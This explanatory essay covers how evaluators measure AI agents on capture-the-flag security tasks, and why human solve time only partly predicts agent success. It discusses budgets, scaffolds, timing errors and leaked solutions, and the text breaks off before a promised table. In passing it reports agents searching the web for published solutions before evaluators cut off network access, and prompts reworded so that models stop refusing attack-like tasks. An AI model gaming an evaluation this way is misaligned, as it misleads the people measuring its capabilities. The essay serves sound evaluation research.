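# How human difficulty and AI difficulty differ on security tasks

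## Two meanings of a hard security task

Governments, AI companies and independent researchers test AI systems on computer-security tasks to find out what those systems could do for an attacker or a defender. The percentage of tasks solved means little to anyone who has not seen the tasks, so evaluators often measure how long each task takes a skilled person and then report the length of task that an AI system can complete, such as ten minutes or a working day. This measure is easy to understand, but it relies on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, which is only partly true of security tasks. A task can be hard because it takes people a long time or because AI systems seldom succeed at it, and some tasks are hard in one sense and easy in the other.

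### The tasks and the agents

Much of the evidence comes from capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), self-contained exercises like those in hacking competitions. The solver must find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to recover a hidden string, the flag. A flag is either right or wrong, so a computer can mark the attempt. *Cybench*, by Zhang, Perry and colleagues, collects 40 of these tasks from four competitions.

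CTF tasks fall into a few categories. In web tasks, the solver looks for a flaw in a website or its server code. Reverse engineering involves working out what a compiled program does without its source code. In cryptography tasks, the flag is protected by a cipher or protocol that contains a mistake. Binary exploitation involves using an error in a running program, often in how it handles memory, to take control of that program. In forensics tasks, the solver searches for evidence in traces such as a corrupted file. AISI (the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models) cautions that each exercise tests a particular skill in isolation. A real attack instead chains dozens of steps across many machines.

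An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. In *Cybench*, it enters a command in a command line, reads the output and chooses the next command. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, memory and instructions, and can determine whether the agent solves a task. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), the agents from *Cybench* and an NYU group both failed two web tasks even with the strongest model, largely because their scaffolds gave little support for interactive web sessions. A commercial agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had that support and solved both.

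Evaluators also set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or part of one). In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the testing firm Irregular gave models from November 2025 and earlier much larger budgets than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. So when an agent fails a task, the result shows only that a given model did not do it with a given scaffold and token budget.

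### Human time, human success, agent success, agent speed

Human solve time is how long a task takes the people who solve it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern that most later work follows. For that paper, METR, a research non-profit, paid professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and security tasks and timed them. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, a kind of average that one very slow person cannot raise much.

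Human time therefore doesn't measure the share of people who succeed. Of 558 timed attempts at METR's longer tasks, 286 succeeded, and on the longest tasks the success rate was often below one half. Some of those failures are weak evidence of difficulty, since METR's pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on. Still, a task would get the same human time whether everyone or only one person in ten finished it in an hour. If nobody finishes a task, there is no time to record. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, for example, describes harder CTFs that novices and technically trained people found very difficult even with eight hours and help from an August 2025 chatbot.

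The two can also come apart in the other direction. *AIRTBench* (2025), a set of exercises in attacking AI systems, includes a task named bear4 that 82% of people solved, in 41.6 hours on average. That is a high share and a long time. (The hours are presumably elapsed time, nights included, because another task on the list averaged 2,439.9 hours, which is more than three months.)

Researchers infer AI difficulty, meaning how hard a task is for agents, from how often an agent succeeds over repeated attempts at the same task. Repetition is necessary because a model's output is partly random, so two attempts from the same starting point can go quite differently. METR makes six runs per task, and AISI's recent CTF results average five.

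An agent's own speed is a fourth quantity, distinct from AI difficulty. Models that solved bear4 needed between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. But these speeds describe only successful attempts. Another *AIRTBench* task took people 1,296.5 hours on average, and three models solved it, each in 10% of its attempts. A task that an agent fails nine times out of ten is hard for that agent, however quick its successes are. The phrase "one-hour time horizon" likewise refers to human time, and means that the agent can replace an hour of human labour half the time (METR, 2026). People often misread it as meaning that an agent can work alone for an hour.

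### The success curve

To get from success rates to a statement in human hours, evaluators fit a success curve, which gives an agent's chance of success as a function of human solve time. With t for the human time in minutes and P for the chance of success, it is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b · log₂ t)))

Here a is the agent's general ability, and b, the slope, is how quickly its chances of success fall as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure picks the a and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely. When b · log₂ t equals a, the exponent is zero and P is one half. This happens at a human time of 2^(a/b), which is the agent's 50% time horizon. Each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of success, P/(1 − P), by exp(−b).

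The logarithm of human time is useful partly because the times vary so widely. First solve times in *Cybench* (how long the first team in the competition took) range from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes, a factor of about 750. Ten extra minutes is a large change for a two-minute task and a negligible one for a day-long task, while a doubling is a comparable change for both. People's times also differ by ratios. Kwa and colleagues found that human times are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. METR (2026), in a later analysis of its modelling assumptions, estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. On METR's 2025 suite, with models from GPT-2 to o3, the logarithm of human time also accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success.

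The logistic curve above assumes that equal increases in log time are equal increases in difficulty, and evaluators have to check that assumption against data. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes, crediting Toby Ord, that reasoning that longer tasks have more steps and any step can go wrong leads to an exponential curve instead.

For an agent with a 60-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling (roughly METR's average), a 15-minute task lies two doublings below the horizon, so a − b · log₂ t is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and P is 77%. A four-hour task lies two doublings above the horizon, which gives −1.2 and 23%. A 60-minute horizon is realistic for early 2025. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) found that, in a competition that March, AI could solve tasks requiring about an hour of effort from a median participant. In the last two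 columns of the table, human time is assumed to determine a task's difficulty completely, so six attempts are independent and each has the predicted chance of success.

| Human solve time | Predicted success | Six successes out of six | Six failures out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 21% | 0.02% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 0.2% | 7% |
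| 4 hours | 23% | 0.02% | 21% |

With a slope of 0.6, the agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. It is 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes, a fifth of its horizon, which agrees with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues measured between the 50% and 80% horizons. With a slope of 0.25, the predicted success rate would be 62% for 15-minute tasks and 38% for four-hour tasks. METR considers any weaker relationship between task length and success too loose for a time horizon to mean much.

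### When a surprise is a mismatch

If this agent fails a 15-minute task that a competent person would think simple, the failure is consistent with the curve. The curve predicts failure in 23% of such attempts, so an evaluator who gives the agent one try at each of forty 15-minute tasks should expect about nine failures. One success on a four-hour task is also consistent with the curve. Most anecdotes about an AI that solved a very hard problem and then failed a trivial one are of this kind, and they don't show a mismatch between human time and AI difficulty.

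If human time alone determined an AI's chance of success, six failures in a row on the 15-minute task would happen about once in 6,500 such tasks, and six successes in a row on a four-hour task would be just as rare.

Runs like these are common. When METR tested GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on around a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an even chance of success, six independent attempts would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 228 METR tasks and 26 models: 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, where a standard success curve with independent attempts predicts about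 60%. Most of METR's tasks are software tasks, so the size of the effect may differ for security. But a predicted success rate of 50% is an average over tasks of that length, many of which the agent can nearly always or nearly never do.

The distance between a task and that average is its residual:

residual = AI difficulty − the difficulty that human solve time predicts

A positive residual means that the task is harder for agents than its human time suggests. If the example agent succeeds in only 23% of many attempts at a 15-minute task, the task is as hard for it as a typical four-hour one, and the residual is roughly four doublings. The fitted curve is also flatter because it averages over tasks that are much easier or much harder for agents than their length suggests, so a slope as shallow as 0.6 already partly reflects this mismatch.

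A mismatch, then, is a residual that persists across repeated attempts and different agents. Repeated attempts rule out bad luck, but other agents are also needed because one agent can fail a task every time because of a problem specific to that agent. The two web tasks in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* would have looked like a mismatch to anyone who ran only the agents with poor browser support. Nguyen and Fithian separate these cases statistically, using one term for a task's difficulty across all models and another for the tendency of one model's runs on the same task to agree. Their method belongs to item response theory, a family of models that estimate test-takers' ability and task difficulty together.

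An error in the human time can also produce a residual that persists. If a task recorded as taking 15 minutes really takes 45, which is within METR's factor of three, the example agent should succeed 56% of the time, not 77%. Every other agent will also do worse than its curve predicts because the human time is wrong. Small residuals may therefore reflect timing errors, but a gap of four doublings is much less likely to.

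Evaluators who publish time horizons know that human difficulty and AI difficulty differ. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calls time horizons "inexact predictors of performance" and says that AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly but easily completes others that people find hard. AISI still uses human times because they provide a measure of autonomy from which it can draw trends, and because it considers them more objective than the alternatives. Its example of how to read a result is that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at security tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite.

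That proviso means that someone worried about one particular ten-minute task cannot infer the agent's chance of success from its horizon, because the task's residual may matter more than its length. The horizon itself also depends on residuals. Kwa and colleagues point out that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for models, so a suite that happens to contain ones that are easy for models raises every model's horizon. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and two or three large residuals among them could shift its longest estimates for all the models it tests.

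## What human times and agent success rates record

An error in the agents' results can create a residual, just as an error in the human time can. For example, a task looks unexpectedly hard if the agents ran out of tokens halfway through. Errors can also hide a real mismatch, and these are harder to notice because the results look as expected.

### Five kinds of human time

Evaluators use at least five kinds of human time for security tasks, and some suites mix them.

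| Kind of time | What it records | What it leaves out or mixes in |
|---|---|---|
| First solve time | Time until the first team in a competition submits the flag | Leaves out all slower teams and the size of the winning one; may include hours spent on other tasks |
| Median time from opening to flag | Time from first access to the task until a correct flag, for the middle solver | Leaves out everyone who never solved it; includes breaks |
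| Timed expert run | Time that a paid specialist needs to finish | Leaves out specialists who gave up or ran out of time |
| Expert estimate | A specialist's judgement of how long the task would take | Involves no attempt at the task |
| AI-assisted estimate | A language model's figure, which a person anchors and reviews | Involves no attempt, and is not independent of AI |

Zhang and colleagues graded *Cybench* by first solve time because it comes from what competitors did, whereas other CTF benchmarks rely on points assigned before any competitor had tried the task. But first solve time measures only the fastest team, and its lead over a typical team depends on how many teams competed. If solvers vary by the factor of three that METR estimated for single attempts, the first of ten independent solvers would typically need a little over a quarter of the usual time, and the first of a hundred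 about an eighth.

First solve times understate human time most on easy tasks, because in a competition an easy task may have hundreds of solvers and a hard one only three. A task with a first solve time of two minutes probably takes an ordinary professional much longer. If first solve times understated every task by the same factor, they would do little harm, since dividing all human times by eight also divides every horizon by eight and leaves the residuals unchanged.

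First solve times can also overstate how long a task takes. The software engineer Sean Peters points out in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025) that competitors usually work in teams and may solve problems in parallel or in sequence. If the clock starts with the competition and a team leaves a task until the second day, its recorded time includes a day spent on something else. By contrast, four people who work on a task together for an hour record one hour, although they may have done four hours of work. Competitions differ in these respects, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a 52-minute task from one contest is difficult to compare with tasks from the others.

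Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, instead measures the time from when a participant downloads the task's files or launches its server to when they submit the flag, then takes the median over participants. Starting the measurement then excludes the wait before a team turns to a task, but if a participant opens the files, sleeps and solves the task in the morning, their time still includes the night.

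The median also covers only people who solved the task. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, the AI safety group Palisade Research analysed a March 2025 competition. Of the 8,129 teams that registered, 3,994 solved at least one task, so more than half have no solve time. The median for an easy task includes both beginners and professionals, while the median for a hard task includes only the strongest teams. Hard tasks therefore look shorter than they would for a fixed group of people, which is the opposite of the distortion in first solve times.

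Palisade tested how much its 50% time horizon depends on who counts as an expert by recalculating it with different shares of the top human teams. The estimates kept "a similar order of magnitude", though that could describe estimates of 30 minutes and two hours, which are two doublings apart. The paper's text gives the headline horizon of about one hour for the median participant, but the caption of the corresponding chart refers to the top 1% of human teams. Anyone comparing this figure with another study's horizon should allow for it being off by a factor of several.

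Timed expert runs come closest to what an agent does. METR generally gives its paid experts the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work quickly. But it averages only the successful times, which can make long tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose an evaluator stops every attempt after four hours, and experts again vary by METR's factor of three. If a task typically takes four hours, half the experts finish it, and the geometric mean of their times is about two hours. If a task typically takes 12 hours, one expert in ten finishes, and the recorded time is about 2 hours 40 minutes, only a third longer than for the first task. Agents that do much worse on the second task would seem to have a special difficulty with it, when the task is simply much longer.

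A success curve that requires a human time for every task leaves out tasks that no human finishes, which can hide tasks that are easier for agents than for people. RAND reports that people without any cyber expertise can now solve the harder CTFs from its study with an AI agent, and such a curve would leave out these successes.

Timed runs are also expensive. AISI has them for just over a third of its tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. It says these estimates could be too high or too low. It has only a few timed runs for its six longest tasks.

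Peters had no professional baselines in his July 2025 study. For two sets of CTFs and a set of exercises in writing terminal commands, he estimated some times himself, asked Claude 4 Opus for others, reviewed its answers and repeated the process. He relied more on the model as tasks grew longer. For the CTFs, he used *Cybench*'s first solve times as reference points, so his estimates are likely to be too short. When a reader objected that a first solve time is the fastest of a group, Peters (2025) agreed that this could be a significant reason his best horizon was only six minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software.

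A further risk with AI-assisted estimates is that a language model may estimate a long human time for a task partly because the task is hard for language models. Estimated times would then follow AI difficulty too closely, and human time would seem to predict AI difficulty better than it does. Peters's study can't show whether this happened, because most of its tasks have no independent human time.

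### Two sets of times for the same benchmarks

In November 2025, *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) announced a follow-up with Jack Payne that would pay a security expert for time estimates and reconcile them with first solve times. The follow-up became a 2026 study by Lyptus Research, a non-profit that grew out of Peters's work. According to Peters's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, it was grounded in a study of ten professional security practitioners. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, it covered 291 tasks.

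The new study covers all five benchmarks from the old one, and their times changed a lot. The Lyptus ranges below are less certain than the others because they come from *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned web summary of the study.

| Benchmark | Peters, July 2025 | Lyptus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (very short terminal tasks) | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
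| NL2Bash (writing terminal commands) | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18.3 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF (beginners' CTFs) | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41.3 minutes |
| NYU CTF (university CTFs) | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35.4 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench (professional CTFs) | 2 minutes to 25 hours (first solve times) | 37.4 minutes to 6.3 hours |

For *Cybench*, the shortest time rose almost twentyfold and the longest fell to a quarter. This is roughly the pattern to expect if first solve times understate how long easy tasks take and sometimes include hours the winning team spent on something else. The times for the beginners' tasks in InterCode-CTF are puzzling in a different way. Zhang and colleagues report that the InterCode-CTF team needed an average of 3.5 minutes per task, which is less than Lyptus's time for the shortest task in the set.

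However, the two studies used different sets of tasks. Peters had 552 tasks in five benchmarks, while Lyptus had 291 in seven, so Lyptus must have dropped many. The summary gives only the ends of each range and doesn't list the tasks that remained. If Lyptus left out the two-minute task and the 25-hour task, part of the narrowing comes from the choice of tasks rather than from how the times were measured. A proper comparison would need both studies' times for each *Cybench* task.

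A change of this size matters even if it leaves the tasks in the same order. The tasks in *Cybench* span about 9.5 doublings of human time using first solve times and 3.3 using Lyptus's times. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts at the shortest task and 10% at the longest. The slope of its success curve would be about 0.46 per doubling with the first set of times and 1.3 with the second. A reader could therefore conclude from the same results that the agent's success falls gradually or steeply with task length, depending on which times they used.

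Horizons from the two studies don't form a trend either. In Peters's study, the best models in mid-2025 had a horizon of six minutes. He estimated that horizons doubled every five months, which would give about 20 minutes by early 2026. Lyptus reported roughly three hours. Faster progress may explain some of the difference, but the human times, the tasks and the agents' budgets also changed.

### How much noise can hide

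Even a clock with no bias gives noisy times, and noise makes human time look less informative about AI difficulty than it really is. Reliability measures the problem. It is the share of the variation in recorded times that reflects real differences between tasks, with the rest being error. If the errors are random, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the times × reliability of the AI difficulties)

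If the true correlation between log human time and AI difficulty is 0.8, the recorded times have a reliability of 0.6, and the AI difficulties contain no error, the observed correlation would be 0.8 × √0.6, or 0.62. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. True human time would therefore account for 64% of the variation in AI difficulty, but the recorded times would account for only 38%. The remaining 62% would look like a mismatch between human and AI difficulty, though 26 percentage points of it would come from errors in the recorded times.

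A reliability of 0.6 is plausible for a suite with one timed run per task. Given METR's factor-of-three spread between single runs, a suite would have this reliability if about two-thirds of its tasks had true lengths within a factor of three of the typical task. Four runs per task would raise the reliability to 0.86 and the observed correlation to 0.74. A wider range of task lengths also raises reliability, because the same timing errors are then small compared with the real differences in length.

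Agent results are also noisy. If the AI difficulties had a reliability of 0.7, for instance because each agent made only one attempt per task, the observed correlation would fall further, to 0.52.

The formula can be used in reverse to correct published correlations upwards only when the errors are random and unrelated to how agents perform. Time limits that cut short the longest tasks violate this condition, and so do AI-assisted estimates that follow AI difficulty. Such estimates could even make the observed correlation higher than the true one.

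### Budgets and repeated attempts

The evaluator decides how long an agent may keep trying. Zhang and colleagues gave the 2024 agents in *Cybench* one attempt of 15 steps, with memory of only the last three steps. They also capped each model's output at 2,000 tokens, but o1-preview often returned an empty response under that cap, so they raised it to 32,768 for that model. Under the lower cap, those empty responses would have counted as failures to solve security tasks.

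Peters allowed between 15 and 25 tool calls, even on tasks with first solve times of many hours. A cap like this can hide tasks that take people a long time but are easy for agents. Long tasks usually need more steps, so agents run out of calls on them most often. Agents' success then falls with human time whether or not they have the necessary skill.

In Lyptus's tests, the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its token budget went from two million to ten million, The Decoder reports. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus re-ran only the tasks that the model had failed. That saves money, but it also gives every failed task a second chance and never retests a lucky success. If the success curve has a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length and attempts are fully independent, a second try at every failure would raise a 3.1-hour horizon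 to about 8.6 hours, even with no extra tokens per attempt.

Luck probably explains much less of the rise than that, because repeated runs on the same task tend to agree, as Nguyen and Fithian found. Re-running the same failures with two million tokens would have shown how much. If the summary's ranges are right, the longest task takes 6.8 hours, so the figure of 10.5 hours is also an extrapolation. Still, a larger token budget almost certainly improves performance. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on simulated network attacks and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computation spent per attempt, with no plateau. If this also holds for CTFs, there is no natural budget at which an evaluator can treat a failure as final.

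Even so, AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task for its time horizons. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon, because their success rate never falls far enough within the suite. A fixed cap also makes models from different years easier to compare. AISI acknowledges that the cap and its simple scaffold understate what models can do, and it allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks. It has also found that recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so the cap understates new models' abilities more than those of older ones.

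One mismatch in AISI's results disappeared when AISI removed the token cap. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six tasks of eight hours or more, so the sixth looked unusually hard for it. Without the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt too.

An agent's success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets and how evaluators count them. An agent with a 30% chance on each independent attempt has a 66% chance of at least one success in three. With the same scaffold, GPT-4o solved five of the 40 *Cybench* tasks in a single attempt and seven when Zhang and colleagues counted the best of three. A first solve time is the fastest among all competitors, so comparing it with an agent's single attempt means comparing an exceptional human result with an ordinary agent result.

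A single attempt per task can also rank models in the wrong order. In Peters's study, the small model o4-mini slightly outperformed the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He found no faults in the logs and thought chance was the most likely reason, although a reader replied that o4-mini did well on many technical benchmarks at the time.

### Scaffolds, settings and refusals

A scaffold can make an agent fail for reasons that have little to do with security. Zhang and colleagues gave two models a terminal they could control interactively, instead of one that ran each command separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from seven solved tasks to eight, while GPT-4o fell from seven to four. GPT-4o often forgot the newline character that submits a command. In one attempt at a forensics task, it received no output and needed eight more commands, out of a total of 15, before it included the character. On the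 cryptography task with the 25-hour first solve time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not reach the task's server through the terminal that ran commands separately, so that failure doesn't show whether it could do the cryptography.

Palisade's own agent, based on Claude Code, solved only five of 62 tasks in the March 2025 competition because its scaffold could not interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the tasks required. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* also cites an older case in which another team raised the published success rate on InterCode-CTF from 40% to 92% in five weeks by improving how the agent worked. Classifying the unsolved 60% as easy for people and hard for AI would have been wrong for most of those tasks.

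A model's generation settings also affect its success rate. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) ran several models on 50 CTF tasks, varying the randomness of the output and the maximum response length. Doubling the maximum length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens cut the number of tasks GPT-4.1 solved from 20 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 38 tasks with one sampling setting at its maximum and mostly 32 to 34 at lower values. Because the comparison is based on first attempts, the difference for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for GPT-4.1's larger drop.

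Shao and colleagues chose the 50 tasks by counting how many of 12 earlier agent configurations solved each one, and called a task hard if at most three did. This method measures AI difficulty without using human times, so it avoids all the timing problems above. However, the 12 configurations came from two related agent systems, so a shared weakness would make a task look hard for AI in general.

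Refusals also cause failures unrelated to skill, because models sometimes decline tasks that look like attacks. Zhang and colleagues met refusals in early trials and changed the prompt to tell the agent that it was a cybersecurity expert assessing a system for weaknesses. After that, only Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused, and rarely. Refusal probably depends more on how a task looks than on how long it takes. A short task that resembles a real attack could therefore get a large positive residual from refusals alone.

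### Broken tasks and leaked solutions

A broken task can look like a real mismatch between human and AI difficulty, because every agent fails it on every attempt, and that pattern usually rules out bad luck. Human times don't help identify broken tasks, because people solved the original versions. Broken tasks are common enough to matter. Peters found some impossible tasks in existing benchmarks, as well as many configuration errors of his own. Old CTFs often depend on several servers and files that no longer work together, so Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for each *Cybench* task and run it automatically to confirm that the task still works.

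After a competition, participants often publish write-ups that explain how they solved each task, and models may be trained on these write-ups or find them online. The task then becomes easy for those models, while its human time stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by the NYU benchmark's developers that Claude 3 beat the median human score on tasks from a 2022 university final but scored nothing on those from 2023, which were newer than its training data. The 2023 tasks may also have been harder, so the comparison doesn't prove that the model had memorised the earlier answers. *Cybench* uses tasks from 2022 to 2024 to reduce the risk of memorisation, and nearly all the successful runs in its first results were on tasks newer than the model's training data. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data ran to April 2024. This protection weakens with each new model,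 because its training data may include the tasks and their write-ups.

Peters thought many of his tasks were almost certainly in the models' training data. He cites analyses in which such overlap raised benchmark scores by up to about 14 percentage points in some cases and by almost nothing in others. He also caught models searching the web for write-ups several times before he restricted their network access. When an agent succeeds by finding a write-up, the result measures how well it can find an answer, which may be useful to an attacker but isn't what the human time measures.

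### Checking an apparent mismatch

Evaluators can rule out most of these errors with five checks. The order matters because a broken task or a leaked solution gives very consistent results, so repeating the test first would only make the error more convincing.

1. Check that someone can solve the task in the agent's own environment. A working solution script should recover the flag with the same files, network access and tools. If it can't, the task has no AI difficulty to measure.

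2. Check the human time. The evaluator needs to know who solved the task, when the clock started and stopped, and how many people tried and failed. A second clock helps, such as an expert run for a task that has only a first solve time. With one timed run, a gap of less than about one and a half doublings (METR's factor of three) may be no more than timing error.

3. If agents fail the task, raise the budget and read the logs. They show whether an attempt ended because the agent had no more ideas, or because it hit a limit, refused or could not use a tool. GPT-5.5's failures on AISI's long task would have dropped out at this point.

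4. If agents find the task surprisingly easy, look for a leak. The evaluator can compare the task's publication date with the end of each model's training data, block web access and search the logs for signs of a known answer. A new version of the task, with changed details and the same underlying weakness, is a stronger test because a memorised solution no longer fits.

5. Repeat the result with fresh attempts, several models and at least one other scaffold. The attempts that first drew attention to the task should not count. Among several hundred tasks, the most extreme results are partly luck, and a new set of runs will usually bring some of them back towards the curve.

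## How well human solve time predicts agent success

Human solve time could predict agent success well in three senses. It could rank tasks correctly, with agents doing worse on tasks that take people longer. It could give accurate probabilities, so that an agent with a three-hour horizon succeeds in about half its attempts at three-hour tasks. Or it could forecast the result on a particular new task. Most published results on security tasks are mainly about ranking, and evidence of correct ranking doesn't establish that the probabilities or forecasts are accurate.

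### Order, probability and single tasks

Rank correlation measures how closely the order of tasks by human solve time matches their order by AI difficulty. It is 1 when the orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Because only the order counts, human times that are far too short for easy tasks can still score perfectly. The measure works badly when many tasks tie. If an agent fails 25 tasks on every attempt, its results give no order among those 25.

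Calibration measures how closely the success curve's predicted probabilities match the agent's success rates. If the curve is well calibrated, about 70% of the attempts with a predicted 70% chance of success will succeed. A well-calibrated curve can still be uninformative. If an agent solves half of a suite, predicting 50% for every task is perfectly calibrated but ignores human time.

To test forecasts for new tasks, evaluators need to fit the curve to some tasks and score its forecasts on the remaining, held-out tasks. The penalty for each forecast is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual result. For a forecast of an 80% chance of success, the penalty is 0.22 if the agent succeeds and 1.61 if it fails. In the strictest test, evaluators hold out an entire benchmark, which shows whether a curve fitted to competition exercises, for example, also predicts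 results on flaws in real software.

Some studies instead publish a pseudo-R², which uses the same penalty:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (total penalty with the success curve / total penalty with a constant forecast)

The constant forecast applies the agent's overall success rate to every task. Pseudo-R² is the fraction by which knowing the human times reduces that forecast's penalty. For an agent that succeeds half the time overall, the constant forecast's penalty is 0.69 per attempt. A pseudo-R² of 0.25 means a penalty of 0.52, the same as from giving the correct outcome a probability of 59% every time. A pseudo-R² of 0.40 corresponds to 66%. Evaluators usually calculate pseudo-R² on the same tasks they used to fit the curve, so it isn't a held-out score, although a curve with only two parameters can't overfit several hundred tasks by much.

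Values like these are not directly comparable to the higher figure from Kwa and colleagues, who attributed 80% of the variation in success on METR's suite to human time. They used each task's average success over many models and runs, which removes much of the luck, whereas pseudo-R² measures how well a curve predicts single attempts. Even an exactly correct curve will score poorly on tasks at the agent's horizon, where each attempt is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

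### Cybench and the 11-minute limit

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran eight models once on each of *Cybench*'s 40 tasks. The number of tasks solved ranged from two for Llama 3 70B to seven for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the tasks with first solve times of up to 11 minutes, 73% were solved by at least one model. Without guidance, no model solved a task with a first solve time above 11 minutes; the longest was 136 times that. They concluded that first solve time is a strong indicator of how difficult a task is for agents.

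This is strong evidence that tasks that take humans longer also tend to be harder for agents. If the solved tasks had been chosen at random from the 40, the chance that all of them would have first solve times of 11 minutes or less would be below one in 400,000. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because the weaknesses become subtler as first solve times grow, and the models seemed to lack the insights that experts also need time to reach.

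However, the result only separates two groups of tasks. All the longer tasks tie at zero, so it can't show whether a 20-minute task was easier for these agents than a 20-hour one. Human time also left a lot unexplained among the short tasks. The eight models had 31 successes between them. A share of 73% requires at least 11 short tasks, which makes at least 88 attempts, so no more than 35% of the attempts at short tasks succeeded. (The paper's introduction claims that most of them did, which doesn't fit its own scores.)

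The pattern was less clear when Zhang and colleagues guided the models by splitting each task into a series of questions that led towards the flag. GPT-4o then solved a task with a first solve time of 52 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an interactive terminal and the best of three attempts, solved one with a first solve time of 2 hours 3 minutes. But with single attempts, the eight models' total successes rose only from 31 to 35 with guidance, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from seven to six. Zhang and colleagues note that first solve time is a noisier indicator here because the competitors had no such questions. The competitors' times include the search for a place to start, and a guided agent skips part of that search.

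Agents passed the 11-minute limit long ago. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports a score of 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 35 *Cybench* tasks. In a November 2025 post, Peters cited Anthropic's figure of about 82% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the company's own subset of the benchmark. The set-ups differed, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure how much better Opus 4.5 is. According to the same post, GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's internal CTF benchmark in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, while the human solve times for the tasks presumably stayed the same.

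*Cybench* no longer separates the leading models well, and RAND wrote in 2026 that CTFs "may be approaching saturation". It can still separate weaker models. In the *CAIBench* tests, the models alias0 and alias1 scored 14% and 31% on it. *Feyospace-v1*, a September 2026 report on models trained for security work, still uses *Cybench*, pooled with two other suites. On one of those suites, NYU CTF, two models built from the same starting model scored 4.8% and 23.4%. *BRIDGE* (2026) also uses *Cybench*, in an attempt to predict how long tasks take people from how models perform on them.

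The benchmark was most useful for testing whether human solve time predicts success when a model solved around half of the tasks. The 2024 models failed too many tasks for their results to be used to rank the hard ones by difficulty, and a model that solves more than 80% fails too few for its results to be used to rank the rest.

### One-second commands and day-long tasks

Peters avoided this problem in July 2025 by combining tasks of very different lengths. He ran nine models, released between 2019 and June 2025, once each on 552 tasks that ranged from one second to 25 hours. The success curves had pseudo-R² values between 0.25 and 0.40, which he considered respectable. He or a language model estimated most of the human times, so these values describe how well estimated time predicts success.

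The study also reports an R² of 0.94, which measures how closely the models' horizons follow an exponential trend over their release dates, not how well human solve time predicts success. On a fixed set of tasks, a horizon is largely another way to express a model's total score. If every model's curve has the same slope, the horizon depends only on how many tasks the model solves, not which ones. Horizons can therefore rise smoothly from year to year even if human time poorly predicts which tasks a model will solve.

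The pseudo-R² depends heavily on the range of task lengths. Suppose an agent has a six-minute horizon, like the best models in Peters's study, and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of human time. Suppose also that its success curve is exactly right, that task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that the agent always or never solves any given task, which is close to what Nguyen and Fithian found. Then the residuals have a standard deviation (their typical size) of π / (√3 × 0.6), or about three doublings, which is a factor of eight in human time. The table shows what an evaluator would find with three ranges of task lengths.

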